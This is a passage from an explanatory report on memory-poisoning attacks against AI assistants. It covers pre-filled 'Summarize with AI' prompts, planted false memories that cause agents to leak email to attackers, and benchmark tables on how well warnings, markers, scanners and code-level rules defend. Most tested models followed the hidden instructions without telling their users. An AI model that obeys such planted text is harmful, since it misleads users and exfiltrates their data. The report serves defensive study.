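In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites to try to add instructions to AI assistants' memory. Such a button opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. On these companies' sites, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, the researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries,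 including health and finance. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Anyone can download ready-made code for the buttons, which its promoters market as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

It is unclear how many of these attempts worked. Microsoft doesn't report how many readers clicked or how many assistants saved the memory. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner losing the company's reserves by following biased investment advice, are hypothetical.

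Unlike Rehberger's attack, which delivered its text inside a document, the buttons deliver theirs as the user's own message. Even an assistant that perfectly separated its user's words from outside content would therefore treat the request as the user's.

In February 2025 Rehberger also planted memories in Google's Gemini, using the delayed technique he had tried on ChatGPT. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) cites this attack, along with other demonstrations on real products, as evidence of a repeating pattern.

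### How often a document can plant a memory

Rehberger's success rates were impressions, but in May 2026 Pulipaka and colleagues published measurements based on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, court cases, computer code and emails. Five hundred of the false memories concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as a liking for a brand, a political opinion or an invented illness. The other 200 concerned actions by an agent, such as sending backups to an attacker's storage.

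The team used one reusable payload and changed only the memory it carried. They found the payload by having one model propose wordings and criticise the failures, over about 200 rounds. None of the six models in the final test took part in this search, so the payload was not tailored to them.

The table gives results for assistants that control their own memory tool, as ChatGPT did in 2024. "Saved" is the percentage of trials in which the model stored the false memory. "Used" is the percentage of later, related conversations or tasks in which a planted memory influenced the model, counting only those where the model had the memory in its context.

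| Model | Saved, behaviour | Saved, action | Used, behaviour | Used, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved a harmful action, but it acted on 60% of those already in its memory. It was also the only model whose refusals regularly mentioned the hidden instruction. The others usually answered the user's question without mentioning it, so their users would not learn that the document was hostile.

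The wording of an attack greatly affects whether it works. When a cruder attack hid the false memory in a fake customer review, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved fewer than 5% of its behaviour memories and Sonnet 4.6 saved none, but the other three models saved between 62% and 79%. A developer who tested only the fake review on GPT-5.5 would have thought the model was nearly safe.

Some assistants leave memory to a separate program, which reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. In the team's version, this program received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false memory had to appear in the reply first. The success rate for behaviour memories fell to 75.0% on GPT-5.5 and 13.6% on Sonnet 4.6. Across the same set of conversations, the strictest of five such programs saved 24% of the false memories and the most permissive saved 64%. ChatGPT's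 newer background process might benefit from a similar separation, but OpenAI has not said whether the process reads documents.

The team also followed individual attacks from the document to the later conversation on every model except DeepSeek. When the later question was related to the memory and a language model chose which memories to retrieve, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for behaviour and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. The 3.0% was for Sonnet 4.6, and the next lowest action success rate was 60.0%.

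Finally, the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 succeeded on each. This shows that a stranger's document could still be used to add to ChatGPT's memory two years after Rehberger's experiments, shortly before OpenAI rebuilt the feature. It doesn't mean that 96% of attacks would work on the real products, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and checked only whether the assistant saved the memory.

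### Would a maintenance memory still spread?

None of the dataset's nine categories of false memory covers a blanket refusal to answer, and none of the published examples is one. The closest category is operational sabotage, which includes changing numbers and breaking file formats. Any conclusion about the maintenance notice therefore has to be inferred from other kinds of false memory.

In 2024, ChatGPT included every memory in the model's context each time. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model select the relevant memories instead, it retrieved planted ones for 90% to 98% of related questions, but for only 3% to 8% of unrelated questions in the behaviour tests and 13% to 18% in the action tests. The selecting model might well retrieve a maintenance memory, because a sentence about how to answer every question is arguably relevant to every question. If it instead treated that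 memory like any other off-topic one, the false notice would appear in a small share of chats.

Many systems use a simpler method, which compares the user's question with each memory and retrieves the closest few, however poor the match. The team tested this with 40 to 60 memories per user. When the system retrieved 15 memories, it included the planted behaviour memory for 34% to 44% of unrelated questions, not much more than the 25% to 38% expected from random selection. When it retrieved five, it included that memory for 3% to 6%. In both cases, it retrieved planted action memories for at least 98% of unrelated tasks, apparently because they resemble ordinary work requests. The method also doesn't protect someone with few memories. If the system retrieves 15 and the user has 10, it loads all of them, as ChatGPT once did.

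Even a memory that reaches the model may have no effect. When the team loaded all memories at once, the planted behaviour memories changed at most 5% of unrelated conversations. Models can easily ignore a liking for a brand of drink when the user asks about train times. The maintenance notice is never off-topic in the same way, so the 5% figure is probably a poor guide to its effect. It matters more that planted memories worked best when the model could follow them and still appear to do what the user had asked. A model can't give a maintenance notice and also answer the question, so newer models may be more likely to disregard it.

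Selective retrieval could also make the attack more convincing. A notice that appears now and then is less suspicious than one that appears in every chat for a week, because it looks like an intermittent fault in the service.

### Saving a memory and acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in October 2026. These included several successors to the models above, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the results don't extend to the newest families.

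Leong's simulated user asked an agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. One document was a fake memo requiring the agent to copy all outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a status email. This test is easier for the attacker than Rehberger's, because the user asked the agent to save something.

Eighteen of the 29 models sent an email to the attacker at least once, and seven did so in at least nine runs out of ten. Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 leaked in one run out of ten, while GPT-5.1 leaked in all ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6 never stored the attacker's address. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the attacker's instruction either, and some saved a security warning about it instead.

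GPT-5.4, a third version of GPT-5.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at first looked safe for another reason. They usually stored the address, but none of them emailed it in 40 runs. However, they had sent almost no email of any kind, since the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, they leaked in 20, 5 and 6 runs out of 20 respectively. A planted memory that has done nothing for weeks may simply not have met the right request. (A maintenance memory has no such delay, because any question will do.)

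The wording of the saved memory also seemed to matter. Across the GPT-5.6 version and Haiku 4.5, the agent leaked in 11 of the 17 runs where it had saved a plain order to forward email, and in none of the 23 runs where it had saved a warning, a note to check first, or nothing about the address.

Low attack rates need checking as carefully as high ones. In an earlier version of Leong's test, a bug made the memory tool discard the attacker's rule. When Leong put the bug back, GPT-5.1 went from leaking in every run to leaking in none.

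### Warnings, markers and scanners

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several defences that add text to the prompt. One was a plain warning in the system prompt against saving memories based only on outside content. Another was an optimised version of this warning, produced by an automated search that repeatedly rewrote the text based on its failures. Another used markers to label the document as untrusted and added a reminder after it. The team then repeated its search for a payload with the defences switched on, as a determined attacker would.

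The table shows the percentage of behaviour memories that each model saved. Where there are two figures, the one on the right is for the adapted attack.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Optimised warning | Markers | Plain warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
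| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

Developers can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on the next. The same few sentences of warning stopped the attack on Gemini but did almost nothing on GPT-5.5. With the optimised warning, Kimi saved 6.2% of the memories at first, but 64.6% once the attack was adapted. Markers worked on GPT-5.5 but not on its immediate predecessor, and the adapted payload imitated them.

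The warnings still let people save memories on purpose, but they would probably not stop Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" prompts. The optimised warning tells the model to save something only when the request appears in the user's own typed message, and a pre-filled link puts the request in that message.

Warnings may also fail once the memory is in place. Leong gave open-weight models four security rules, including one against emailing any address that the user had not provided in the current session. For the seven models with reproducible results, the attack succeeded every time, with or without the rules. Another benchmark, *MemPoison* (2026), found that defences applied when a memory is saved were much weaker against attacks more complex than directly corrupting a memory.

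A different approach is to use a scanner, a separate model that reads the document first and removes any hostile passage. The best one that Pulipaka and colleagues tried, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the payload. Leong's results suggest that the scanning model has to be reasonably capable. Two small models never flagged the fake compliance memo, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on harmless compliance documents. However, every trial used the same memo, and an attacker could write one that is harder to detect.

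### Rules outside the model

An application can also enforce rules in ordinary code, and Das and colleagues measured the drawbacks of doing so. In their benchmark, a simulated email assistant reads one hostile message and saves a memory from it. The memory does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and then makes the assistant forward the user's words to the attacker. An automated search developed a new attack for each combination of memory system and defence, and the researchers triggered each one after 100 harmless sessions.

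One of the memory systems tested closely resembles ChatGPT's in 2024, with an explicit list that the application puts into every prompt. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, and the assistant averaged a 74% success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task.

The rule most relevant to the maintenance attack blocks all memory writes for the rest of a session once the assistant has read anything untrusted. Rehberger had looked for a similar control in ChatGPT in May 2024. The rule reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, and it would stop a maintenance document too. But average task success fell to 54%, and every task that relied on remembering something from an email session failed. Under the same rule, ChatGPT couldn't save a user's work history after reading a CV they had uploaded. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes a more general tradeoff,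 in which saving and retrieving memories freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

The other rules would be less useful against a maintenance memory. One labels every memory from an untrusted session and forbids the assistant to send anything after retrieving one. Das and colleagues proved that this prevents the theft in their model of the system, but task success fell to 51%. The rule wouldn't stop a maintenance memory, which doesn't need to send anything. When each memory was cut to 80 characters, the attack on the explicit list still succeeded 85% of the time, and an order to refuse every question fits easily within that limit.

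Another rule stores only what the user has typed. The researchers did not apply it to the explicit list, because hostile text could make the model itself call the memory tool. In a system that searches past conversations, the rule reduced the attack's success from 85% to 5%, while average task success fell from 99% to 89%. That is the best trade-off of the four for Gemini, but the rule would let through a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button, because it looks like something the user typed.

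Leong removed the tool that the agent used to read back its saved memories. This stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models. In a further test on Amazon's cloud service, however, the attack still worked on three models because they went back to the company's files and found the original memo. Mistral Large 3 leaked data this way in 39 of 40 runs.
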